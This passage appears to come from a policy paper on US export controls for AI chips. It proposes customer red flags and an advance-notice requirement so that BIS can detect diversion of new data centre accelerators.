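BIS could also publish red flags for new hardware. It would have to act first, but it could do so quickly, since it can issue guidance without the public comment period that many regulations go through. The May 2025 guidance on diversion concentrates on chips in the 3A090.a class. The illustration of the 40 buyers suggests that useful flags should describe the unusual customer, not the unusual product. They might include the following:

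- The customer asks the maker to leave eight-bit operation out of the datasheet but keep it in the hardware.
- It refuses engineering help that every other buyer of the chip has needed.
- It ordered the chips for a chatbot but wants help with radar images.
- It wants a version without modern silicon and cannot give a technical or commercial reason.

Such flags would make it harder for a seller to claim it had not understood a warning, but they would not help against a buyer who reads the same list and prepares better answers.

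Requiring advance notice would tell BIS about sales even when the seller sees nothing suspicious. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that the October 2023 rule created a licence exception that requires exporters to notify BIS before they ship certain chips just below the top limit. It covers only chips on the control list, so the maker of Chip A does not have to use it. BIS could add a similar duty for the first sale of any new type of data centre accelerator to a country in Group D:5. With a few dozen buyers, the paperwork would be modest, and officials could check each name against intelligence that the seller does not have. BIS would still have to define a data centre accelerator, but if the definition wrongly covered a harmless seller, that seller would face a form and a short wait rather than a lost sale.
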